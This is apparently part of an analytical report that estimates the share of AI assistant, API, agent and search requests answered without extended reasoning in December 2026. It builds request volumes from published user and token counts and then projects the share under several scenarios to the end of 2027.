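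The best data are for ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.63 billion messages a day on its individual plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that July, which works out to about 3.75 messages a day per weekly user. If a typical weekly user opened ChatGPT five days a week, that is about five messages on each of those days.

No newer official message count seems to exist, but a recent user count does. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) gives over 1.2 billion weekly users in December. At the 2025 rate per user, they would send 4.5 billion messages a day. The rate has probably risen, since OpenAI found that people send more messages after six months than when they signed up, but new users keep bringing the average down. A central estimate of 5 billion messages a day allows for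 modest growth.

The high case is based on earlier growth in daily messages per user. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists 200 million weekly users for August 2024, which implies about 2.3 messages a day per user that summer. If the rate rose again by as much as it did between 2024 and 2025, the total would reach about 7.5 billion messages a day.

Other companies report how many users their assistants have, not how many messages they handle. Google's Gemini app reached one billion users by October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports over a billion monthly users for Meta AI in autumn 2025 and over 100 million for the search company Perplexity in April 2026. It also warns that these monthly counts can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's weekly ones. If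 we guess that half of Gemini's and Meta AI's monthly users are active in a given week, and that they send half as many messages per person as ChatGPT's users, the two products handle about 1.9 billion messages a day. Claude is probably much smaller, since Anthropic disclosed only about 40 million customers when it went public in November.

The volume of API requests has to be estimated from token counts. Google's APIs processed 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026). That is 46 trillion a day. The last reliable figure for OpenAI's API is 6 billion a minute, which OpenAI (2025) published at its October 2025 developer conference. If OpenAI's API has grown as fast as Google's, it now handles about 35 trillion tokens a day. Adding 50% to the combined figure for Anthropic and other providers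 brings the total to about 120 trillion tokens a day.

Coding agents generate part of that total. If they account for half, as programming did on OpenRouter, 60 trillion tokens are left for other uses. At 4,000 tokens per request, including the input, that is 15 billion requests a day, or three times the number of ChatGPT messages. The 4,000-token figure is an assumption, and at 12,000 tokens per request the number would fall to 5 billion. Employees' chats on ChatGPT's business plans add little, since even 15 million employees sending ten messages a day would add only 150 million.

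For coding agents, the same token total gives 3 billion requests a day if each request has 20,000 tokens. An estimate based on user counts is lower. OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work together passed 10 million weekly users in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). This is OpenAI's own count, from the weeks after a major launch. Google's coding tool, Antigravity, had 2.4 million weekly users, according to Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). If each person runs ten tasks a day on three days a week, and each task takes 12 calls, these products make about 640 million calls a day. Doubling that to include Claude Code, Cursor and other tools gives 1.3 billion. The central figure of 2 billion lies between the two estimates.

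OpenAI's new personal agents, called dots, belong in the same segment as coding agents because they work without waiting for a message. Dots reached the Plus plan only in December, and OpenAI has not said how many requests they make.

AI search has the weakest data. Pichai said that Google's AI Mode has over one billion monthly users, but not how many answers it produces. Google is also merging AI Mode, AI Overviews and ordinary search into one product, so it is becoming less clear which searches count as AI use.

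Google's total token count allows a rough estimate of how many AI search answers it produces. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that Google's consumer and developer products handled 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026. The APIs were then handling between 16 and 22 billion tokens a minute, or at most about 0.95 quadrillion a month. That leaves at least 75 trillion tokens a day for Google's own products. If a third of those go to search, and each answer takes 5,000 tokens including the pages the model reads, Google produces 5 billion AI search answers a day. This number can help test how much search could matter, but it is too speculative to include in a total.

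| Segment | Requests a day | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual plans | 5 billion (4 to 7.5) | Inferred from a 2025 message count and current users |
| Other assistants | 2 billion (1 to 5) | Assumed, using published user counts |
| Business and API calls | 15 billion (5 to 40) | Inferred from published tokens, with an assumed length |
| Coding and other agents | 2 billion (1 to 6) | Assumed, using published users and tokens |
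| AI search | 5 billion, only as a test | Assumed |

These volumes leave out services in China, where ByteDance's Doubao models alone processed over 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026.

### The estimates for December 2026

| What the share measures | Direct-answer share | Central figure |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to ChatGPT on individual plans | 81% to 98% | 94% |
| Messages to all assistants | 61% to 97% | Not supported |
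| All requests, without AI search | 45% to 85% | Not supported |
| Output tokens, without AI search | 10% to 70% | Not supported |
| Consequential tasks | 25% to 75%, possibly wider | Not supported |

The ranges show the values the estimate could take if each input lies within its stated limits. Those limits are judgements, so the ranges are not statistical margins of error.

### Consumer messages

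The ChatGPT estimate depends on how many people have a quick default and how many have a slider. According to IT之家, ChatGPT had over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million business users in February 2026. If the 100 million paying users in December split in the same proportion, about 85 million were consumers. Some of those pay for Go, which has the same default as the free plan. Assuming 60 million have Plus or Pro, they make up 5% of weekly users. If they send three times as many messages as the average user, they send 15% of all messages.

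The other 85% come from free and Go users. They get GPT-5.6 Luna and have to press a Think button for more reasoning, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. The earlier conversion from users to messages put their direct share at 93% to 99%, and 97% is a reasonable central estimate. For Plus and Pro, the central estimate is 80%, with a high case of 92% and a low case of 10%. The low case assumes that the slider starts at Medium and few people change it.

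central share = 0.85 × 97% + 0.15 × 80% = 94%

The slider's starting level can reverse the result for Plus but has a limited effect on ChatGPT as a whole. If only 10% of Plus and Pro messages were answered directly and the free share stayed at 97%, the total would fall to 84%.

The 94% also depends on counting quick replies as direct, even if Luna generates a few reasoning tokens when nobody presses Think.

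Including other assistants makes the range much wider. Gemini's default could give direct answers to anywhere from about 10% to 95% of messages, and Meta AI's defaults still need checking. With 5 billion ChatGPT messages and 2 billion for other assistants, the overall direct share is 61% if the shares for ChatGPT and the others are both at their low values, and 97% if both are at their high values. Using 50% for the other assistants would give 81%, but that 50% is only the middle of a range, and no separate evidence supports it.

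### All requests

The next calculation adds API calls and agents. Most of the 2025 figures for the direct share of API use were between 58% and 95%, including Volcano Engine's 82% if it measures requests. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have turned reasoning on by default in many newer models. The central estimate is 65% to account for that change. The low estimate, 30%, applies if most customers have moved to those models and kept the default. The high estimate, 90%, applies if a few very large customers turn reasoning off for routine work. For agents, the calculation uses the earlier range for models that reason by default.

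| Segment | Requests a day | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5 billion | 81% | 94% | 98% |
| Other assistants | 2 billion | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Business and API calls | 15 billion | 30% | 65% | 90% |
| Coding and other agents | 2 billion | 18% | 64% | 83% |
| Total | 24 billion | 38% | 70% | 92% |

The four shares are unlikely to all be at their low values at once, or all at their high ones. If the errors are independent, taking the square root of the sum of the squared changes from each segment gives a range of 47% to 86%, or roughly 45% to 85%. The errors may not be fully independent, because OpenAI and Google each set defaults in several segments, but API calls account for most of the uncertainty either way.

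The sensitivity test makes this clear. Each row changes one input and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Range tested | Total direct share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct share of API calls | 30% to 90% | 48% to 85% |
| Direct share of other assistants | 10% to 95% | 66% to 73% |
| Direct share of agent calls | 18% to 83% | 66% to 71% |
| Direct share of ChatGPT messages | 81% to 98% | 67% to 71% |
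| Number of API calls | 5 to 40 billion | 73% to 67% |
| Number of ChatGPT messages | 4 to 7.5 billion | 69% to 72% |
| Number of agent calls | 1 to 6 billion | 70% to 69% |

The number of API calls is very uncertain, but an eightfold change in it moves the overall direct share by only 6 percentage points, because the central estimate of the direct share for API calls is close to the overall figure. The number matters much more if that central estimate is wrong. If the direct share for API calls were 30%, the overall share would be 39% with 40 billion calls and 61% with 5 billion.

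This is also why 70% is a poor headline figure. It rests mostly on a judgement about API defaults and settings, for which there is no market-wide measurement from 2026. A provider could replace that judgement by publishing the fraction of its API requests that use zero reasoning tokens.

Pichai calls the Gemini Flash models the "workhorse" of Google's range and reports very strong demand for them, which is one reason to expect many direct API calls at Google. Flash-Lite's "minimal" default counts as direct here, but the full Flash models use extended reasoning by default, and Google doesn't publish what share of customers uses each.

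AI search could move the estimate in either direction. Adding 5 billion search answers a day puts the share answered without extended reasoning at 75% if all are direct and 58% if a model reasons before every one. There is weak evidence both for and against heavy use of reasoning. Pichai reported that the cost of an AI Mode response had fallen to its lowest level since launch, which is consistent with little reasoning, though he credited hardware and engineering. The Free Press Journal reports that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary ones, so they may include harder questions that benefit from reasoning.

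Adding Doubao would have a similar effect. If its requests average 6,400 tokens, as OpenRouter's did, it handles about 28 billion requests a day, more than all the other segments combined. The overall direct share would be 76% if Doubao's share matched Volcano Engine's old figure of 82%, but 54% if only 40% of Doubao's requests are now direct.

### Tokens

Estimating output tokens requires further assumptions about length. Suppose a direct answer averages 300 tokens in chat and 150 through an API, and a reasoned output is five times as long, in line with the Alibaba data. For agents, the invented invoice task gives about 70 tokens for a direct call and 760 for a reasoned one.

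With each segment at its central direct share, direct requests produce about 3.3 trillion output tokens a day and reasoned requests about 6.4 trillion. Direct requests therefore account for 34% of output tokens, less than half their share of requests. The estimate ranges from 13%, with every segment at its low direct share, to 71%, with every segment at its high one.

The length of reasoning matters almost as much. If reasoned outputs are twice as long as assumed, the central result drops to 20%, and if they are half as long, it rises to 50%. So a new model that reasons more briefly could change the token share considerably, even if models reason just as often.

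Counting input tokens as well as output tokens nearly reverses the split between direct and reasoned requests. If input and output together average 4,000 tokens per API request, 20,000 per agent call and 1,500 per chat message, and direct and reasoned requests have equally long prompts, about 63% of all tokens belong to direct requests. The output share better measures the work of generating text, while the total mostly reflects the long files and conversations that people and agents send to models. For the same reason, Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month can't be used to measure reasoning.

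### Consequential tasks

The share of consequential tasks done without extended reasoning is the least certain estimate. It has all the uncertainty of the request share, plus three unknowns: how common consequential work is in each segment, whether models use extended reasoning more often for such work, and how many requests make up a task.

A calculation with two invented mixes of 100 consequential tasks shows how much these unknowns matter. The first mix has 60 chat questions, 30 API jobs and 10 agent tasks, and the second has 20, 40 and 40. Each chat question and API job is a single request, and every agent task counts as reasoned because the model reasons at least once. If consequential tasks get reasoning as often as other tasks do, 90% of the chat questions and 65% of the API jobs get direct answers. If people and developers turn on reasoning more often when the stakes are high, those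 shares might be 60% and 30%.

| Mix of consequential tasks | Same use of reasoning as elsewhere | More reasoning when stakes are high |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly chat questions | 74% | 45% |
| Many agent tasks | 44% | 24% |

No published data support one of these four cases over the others. They range from 24% to 74%, but a different mix could fall outside that range. Even the direction of the second effect is uncertain, because many important questions look simple.

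It is easier to say something useful about the number of consequential questions than about their share. If only 2% of ChatGPT messages on individual plans are consequential, that is 100 million a day. In the central case, 6% of ChatGPT messages get reasoning. Even if consequential questions got it five times as often, at 30%, 70 million a day would still get direct answers. The 2% is an assumption, and the result scales in proportion to it, so assuming 1% would give 35 million.

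Most of those answers may well be correct. Asianet Newsable reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.6 Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. It doesn't give GPT-5.5 Instant's error rate, so the 70 million can't be converted into a number of mistakes.

### Two mistakes that would distort the result

Over half of OpenRouter's tokens went through reasoning models in late 2025, but that share includes inputs and answers given without reasoning, so it can't be used as the share of requests that involved reasoning. Models on OpenRouter probably reasoned on between 5% and 42% of requests. At 15 billion API calls a day, that range gives 750 million to 6.3 billion reasoned calls, whereas a 50% share would give 7.5 billion. Applying 50% to ChatGPT would give 2.5 billion reasoned messages a day, about eight times the central estimate of 300 million.

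Altman said in August 2025 that 7% of free users used reasoning each day, which is a share of users, not messages. Under the assumptions above, ChatGPT's free and Go users now send about 4.25 billion messages a day. In the low case of the earlier conversion, 1.4% of those messages, or about 60 million, would be answered with reasoning. Misreading the 7% as a share of messages would give about 300 million.

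The mistake is hard to notice in the direct share, which would be 93% instead of 98.6%. But the reasoned share would be 7% instead of 1.4%, so anyone using it to plan computing capacity would expect five times too much reasoning. In the central case, the two shares happen to be equal on the free plan, but not on Plus.

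## Judging whether the share is rising or falling

Two figures show a trend only if they count the same unit, for the same group of users, under the same rules. The estimate of 70% of requests for December 2026 has no comparable earlier figure, so it can't show whether the share is rising or falling. Only a few public series come close to meeting these conditions, and all of them end in 2025.

| Series | Period | What it counts | Change |
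|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free plan | Before and after 7 August 2025 | Users who use reasoning on a given day | Under 1% to 7% |
| ChatGPT Plus | Before and after 7 August 2025 | Users who use reasoning on a given day | 7% to 24% |
| Poe | January to May 2025 | Messages sent to reasoning models | About 2% to 10% |
| OpenRouter | Early 2025 to November 2025 | Tokens in requests to reasoning models | Near zero to over 50% |
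| OpenAI's API | The year to late 2025 | Reasoning tokens per organisation | About 320 times as many |

Every series rises, so people and developers clearly used more reasoning as 2025 went on. But the series can't be joined into one curve, because they count different things. Under the conversions used earlier, Poe's 10% stays at 10% of requests, the 24% for ChatGPT Plus becomes about 14%, and OpenRouter's 50% becomes somewhere between 5% and 42%. The converted figures are consistent with a rise, a fall or no change.

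The ChatGPT series probably reversed soon after it ended, because OpenAI removed the router from the free plan that December.

OpenAI could publicly track this share over time with little effort by adding whether the model reasoned to *Signals individual data* (2026), which already sorts messages by topic, region, age group and whether they concern work. Outsiders can start a smaller series by sending questions to a free Claude account every few months and counting the replies that include reasoning. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 390 questions per round, or fewer if the tester reuses the same questions each round.

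### Mode change and mix change

The total share can change for two reasons. *Mode change* happens within a segment, when people or developers switch between direct answers and reasoning, or when default settings change. *Mix change* happens when one segment's traffic grows faster than another's.

A hypothetical market shows how much the overall share can change when only the mix of requests changes. The share answered without extended reasoning stays at 90% for chat, 75% for API calls and 30% for agents, while the number of requests in each segment changes.

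| Segment | Direct share | Requests before | Direct before | Requests after | Direct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 60 | 54 | 45 | 40.5 |
| API | 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 20 | 15 |
| Agents | 30% | 15 | 4.5 | 35 | 10.5 |
| Total | | 100 | 77.25 | 100 | 66 |

The overall share of direct answers falls from 77% to 66%, though nobody changed mode. This can happen even if chat grows. If the whole market doubled to 200 requests with the new mix, chat would grow from 60 requests to 90, and direct answers would rise by 71% while their share fell.

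A mode change could produce the same fall, so the total alone can't show which of the two happened. If the mix stayed at 60/25/15 and the direct share of API calls dropped from 75% to 30%, the total would also be 66%.

With data on each segment, the change can be split as follows:

mode effect = sum over segments of (average weight × change in direct share)

mix effect = sum over segments of (average direct share × change in weight)

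If the mix moves to 45/20/35 and the direct share of API calls also falls from 75% to 60%, the total drops by 14.25 points, to 63%. API calls have an average weight of 22.5%, so the mode effect is 0.225 × −15, or about −3.4 points. The other 10.9 points of the drop come from the change in mix.

The direct share, meaning the share answered without extended reasoning, can also mislead when it covers only one segment and work moves to another. Suppose a group of people send 100 chat messages, 10 of which are answered with reasoning. They then move five of those 10 harder jobs to a coding agent, which makes 60 calls and reasons on 15 of them. Chat now has 95 messages, five of them answered with reasoning, so its direct share rises from 90% to 95%. Across chat and the agent together, the direct share falls to 87%. OpenAI's public message data exclude Codex, so a direct share calculated from them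 could rise only because work moved to Codex.

### Where the traffic is going

Agents grew much faster than chat in 2026. In the table below, the ChatGPT counts come from IT之家. The March figure for Codex comes from Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026), and the June figure comes from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The combined counts for Codex and ChatGPT Work come from The Next Web and from Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The Claude Code revenue comes from Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026).

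| Product | Measure | From | To | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Weekly users | Over 900 million (February) | 1.2 billion (autumn) | 1.3 times |
| Codex | Users | 1.6 million (early March) | Over 5 million (early June) | 3 times |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | Weekly users | 10 million (21 July) | Over 35 million (late September) | 3.5 times |
| Claude Code | Annualised revenue | About $2.5 billion (February) | Over $14 billion (June) | Over 5 times |

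The agent counts come from OpenAI, and what they cover is not entirely consistent. Huxiu recounts that in August the head of Codex claimed 20 million weekly users for Codex, while internal figures obtained by CNBC showed about 20 million for OpenAI's coding and work agents together. Promotions also increased use, since Altman repeatedly reset usage caps to encourage it.

Claude Code's growth then slowed. It grew 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8% for Codex, according to TickerTrends, a data-tracking service cited by Huxiu. If those rates lasted a year, Claude Code would roughly double and Codex would grow about twelvefold. Anthropic's total revenue, most of it from usage-based charges, was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Revenue also depends on prices and the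 length of each request, so it is only a rough guide to the number of calls.

Developers' other traffic also grew. OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* reports over 15 billion API tokens a minute, compared with 6 billion in October 2025. The post must date from between March and June 2026, because it reports 3 million weekly Codex users. AI search has no comparable series, because Google doesn't publish how many AI answers its search produces.

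There are still only about 3% as many agent users as ChatGPT had weekly users in September, but they produce a disproportionate amount of text. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex with ChatGPT using OpenAI's data for the four weeks to 11 June.

| Accounts | Users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
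| Business and Enterprise plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

On individual plans, a typical Codex user therefore generated at least 16 times as many tokens on Codex alone as the average user did on both products. These shares will have risen since June. If individual users' agent output has grown fourfold and their chat output has grown by a fifth, agents now produce about 40% of their output tokens.

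Codex and ChatGPT use don't correspond exactly to agent and chat use. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns used an outside tool, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. OpenAI's dots, which work without waiting for a message, make the distinction even less clear. According to Mediasat, dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise and cost nothing extra until 13 January 2027. Usage figures for this winter may therefore partly reflect the free period.

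This growth may have had little effect on the share of requests answered directly. Agents often reason on the first call and then act directly on the next several, so the central estimate for the direct share of their calls is 64%, close to the 70% for all requests. If agent calls grew tenfold from 2 billion a day and nothing else changed, the overall direct share would fall only from 70% to 67%. If agents answer just 18% of their calls directly, the low end of the range, the same growth would reduce the overall share from 66% to 45%. The overall share therefore depends more on how often agents reason after the first call than on how fast their calls grow.

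### Forces that lower the share

Reasoning is getting cheaper. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Anthropic told investors Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. Cost was one of the reasons Volcano Engine gave in 2025 for the low use of deep thinking, so this saving should make developers less inclined to turn reasoning off. But the evidence is indirect. Companies present themselves at their best in a prospectus, and the saving could come from shorter reasoning or fewer calls, neither of which would necessarily change the direct share.

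Automatic effort has a less predictable effect. It lowers the direct share when it replaces a setting of "off", as it did for developers who moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and raises it when it replaces a model that always reasons. In ChatGPT, by contrast, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro in September 2026. The API changes probably matter more across the market, because they affect more requests.

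People are also giving agents longer jobs. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who set at least one task in a month that would take an experienced person an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For tasks of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated these times from the text of the prompts. Both shares would also rise if people sent more prompts of the same kind, but the twelvefold increase for tasks of eight hours or more is hard to explain that way alone.

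As jobs get longer, the share of tasks completed without extended reasoning falls, because a long job almost always includes some reasoning. The share of requests answered without it could still rise if most of the extra requests just open files and run tests.

### Forces that raise it

In December 2025, OpenAI made quick answers the default on its free plan again, reportedly in part because many people dislike waiting. The Decoder argued that OpenAI should instead have taught people why a slower answer can be better.

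OpenAI also has to keep free use cheap. Free accounts are limited to one model and a single reasoning mode, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI can more easily afford to give them unlimited text chats if most messages need no reasoning tokens.

Voice could add many short, quick replies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026) lists up to three hours of voice a day on Go and Plus and 15 hours on the $100 Pro plan. At two replies a minute, three hours is 360 replies, far more than most people would get by typing. If voice added 2 billion direct replies a day to the market, the direct share would rise from 70% to 72%. The effect would be smaller to the extent that ChatGPT passes hard spoken questions to a reasoning model, which it can do.

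As models get better at answering quickly, users have less reason to wait for extended reasoning. On financial, medical and legal prompts, OpenAI found that replies containing any factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't say how much the newer models reasoned in the test. If they used a quick setting, the result shows that direct answers became much more reliable, but if they reasoned, it supports waiting.

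These forces act on different segments, so they don't balance. Impatience and the cost of the free plan mostly affect free chat, where the direct share is already about 97%. If free and Go users stopped using reasoning altogether, the overall direct share would rise by only half a percentage point. The API share could change much more, and a 15-point fall there would lower the overall share by about 9 points. To offset that, something would have to raise the direct share among developers, such as more high-volume work with reasoning set to "none".

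### Projections to the end of 2027

There appears to be no published forecast of the direct-answer share. Altman predicted in 2025 that the use of reasoning would grow, but gave no number or date. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the way OpenAI's staff use AI may indicate future use. In OpenAI departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026. But OpenAI held training sessions for its staff and set no usage limits, and few employers will do the same.

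The projections below start from the December 2026 estimate. In every scenario, ChatGPT rises from 5 billion to 6.5 billion messages a day, other assistants from 2 billion to 3 billion, API calls from 15 billion to 30 billion, and agent calls from 2 billion to 10 billion. The scenarios differ in how often models reason.

- **Reasoning defaults spread.** Developers move to newer models and mostly keep their settings, while chat stays as it is.
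- **Quick answers hold.** Developers turn reasoning off for routine work, and other assistants adopt quick defaults like ChatGPT's.
- **Chat becomes automatic.** OpenAI merges ordinary chat with Work, as it plans to, and lets the model set the effort for everyone. Other companies follow.

| Direct-answer share | December 2026 | Defaults spread | Quick answers hold | Chat becomes automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
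| ChatGPT messages | 94% | 94% | 96% | 60% |
| Other assistants | 50% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| API calls | 65% | 50% | 75% | 35% |
| Agent calls | 64% | 64% | 70% | 40% |
| **All requests** | 70% | 59% | 76% | 39% |
| **Output tokens** | 34% | 23% | 40% | 11% |
| **Consequential tasks** | 74% | 60% | 77% | 31% |

The token row keeps the earlier assumptions about length. The row for consequential tasks starts from the mix that is mostly chat questions, one possible starting point. It assumes that 10 of every 100 such tasks move from chat to agents if defaults spread, 20 if chat becomes automatic, and none if quick answers hold. If the starting mix had many agent tasks instead, the spread of defaults would lower the share from 44% to 29%, a similar drop.

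The spread of reasoning defaults seems the most likely of the three scenarios, because the defaults have already changed and developers only have to upgrade. In that scenario, the share of requests falls by about 11 points, 2 from growth in traffic and 9 from the API settings. A fall in the share of requests during 2027 seems about twice as likely as a rise, though this is a judgement. Repeating the estimate a year from now would probably not detect an 11-point fall, because the uncertainty about today's level is much larger, running from 45% to 85%.

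A large provider could test the projection for requests by measuring the share of its API calls that use zero reasoning tokens at the start and end of 2027. If that share held steady or rose, the "defaults spread" scenario would be wrong for that provider. An early sign of this would be a new flagship model with reasoning off by default, as it was in GPT-5.1. The automatic-chat scenario would be wrong if OpenAI completed the merger and left free users on a quick default.

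The token projection is more fragile. If reasoned outputs became half as long and the rest of the "defaults spread" scenario held, direct answers would account for 37% of output tokens, slightly more than today. Anyone tracking this share therefore has to record both the number and the average length of reasoned outputs.

For consequential tasks, the projected fall depends on agents spreading beyond software. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that non-developers' use of Codex on individual plans has grown 137-fold since August 2025, from a small base. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that among enterprise customers, weekly Codex users in legal work grew 108-fold after February 2026, compared with 5-fold among engineers. But in the firms where Johnston and colleagues could see job titles, Codex still produced only 1.9% of the average legal user's output tokens. If that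 figure stayed in the low single digits through 2027, or if parents and tenants kept taking their questions to a free chat window, the estimate that 10 in 100 tasks move to agents would be too high.
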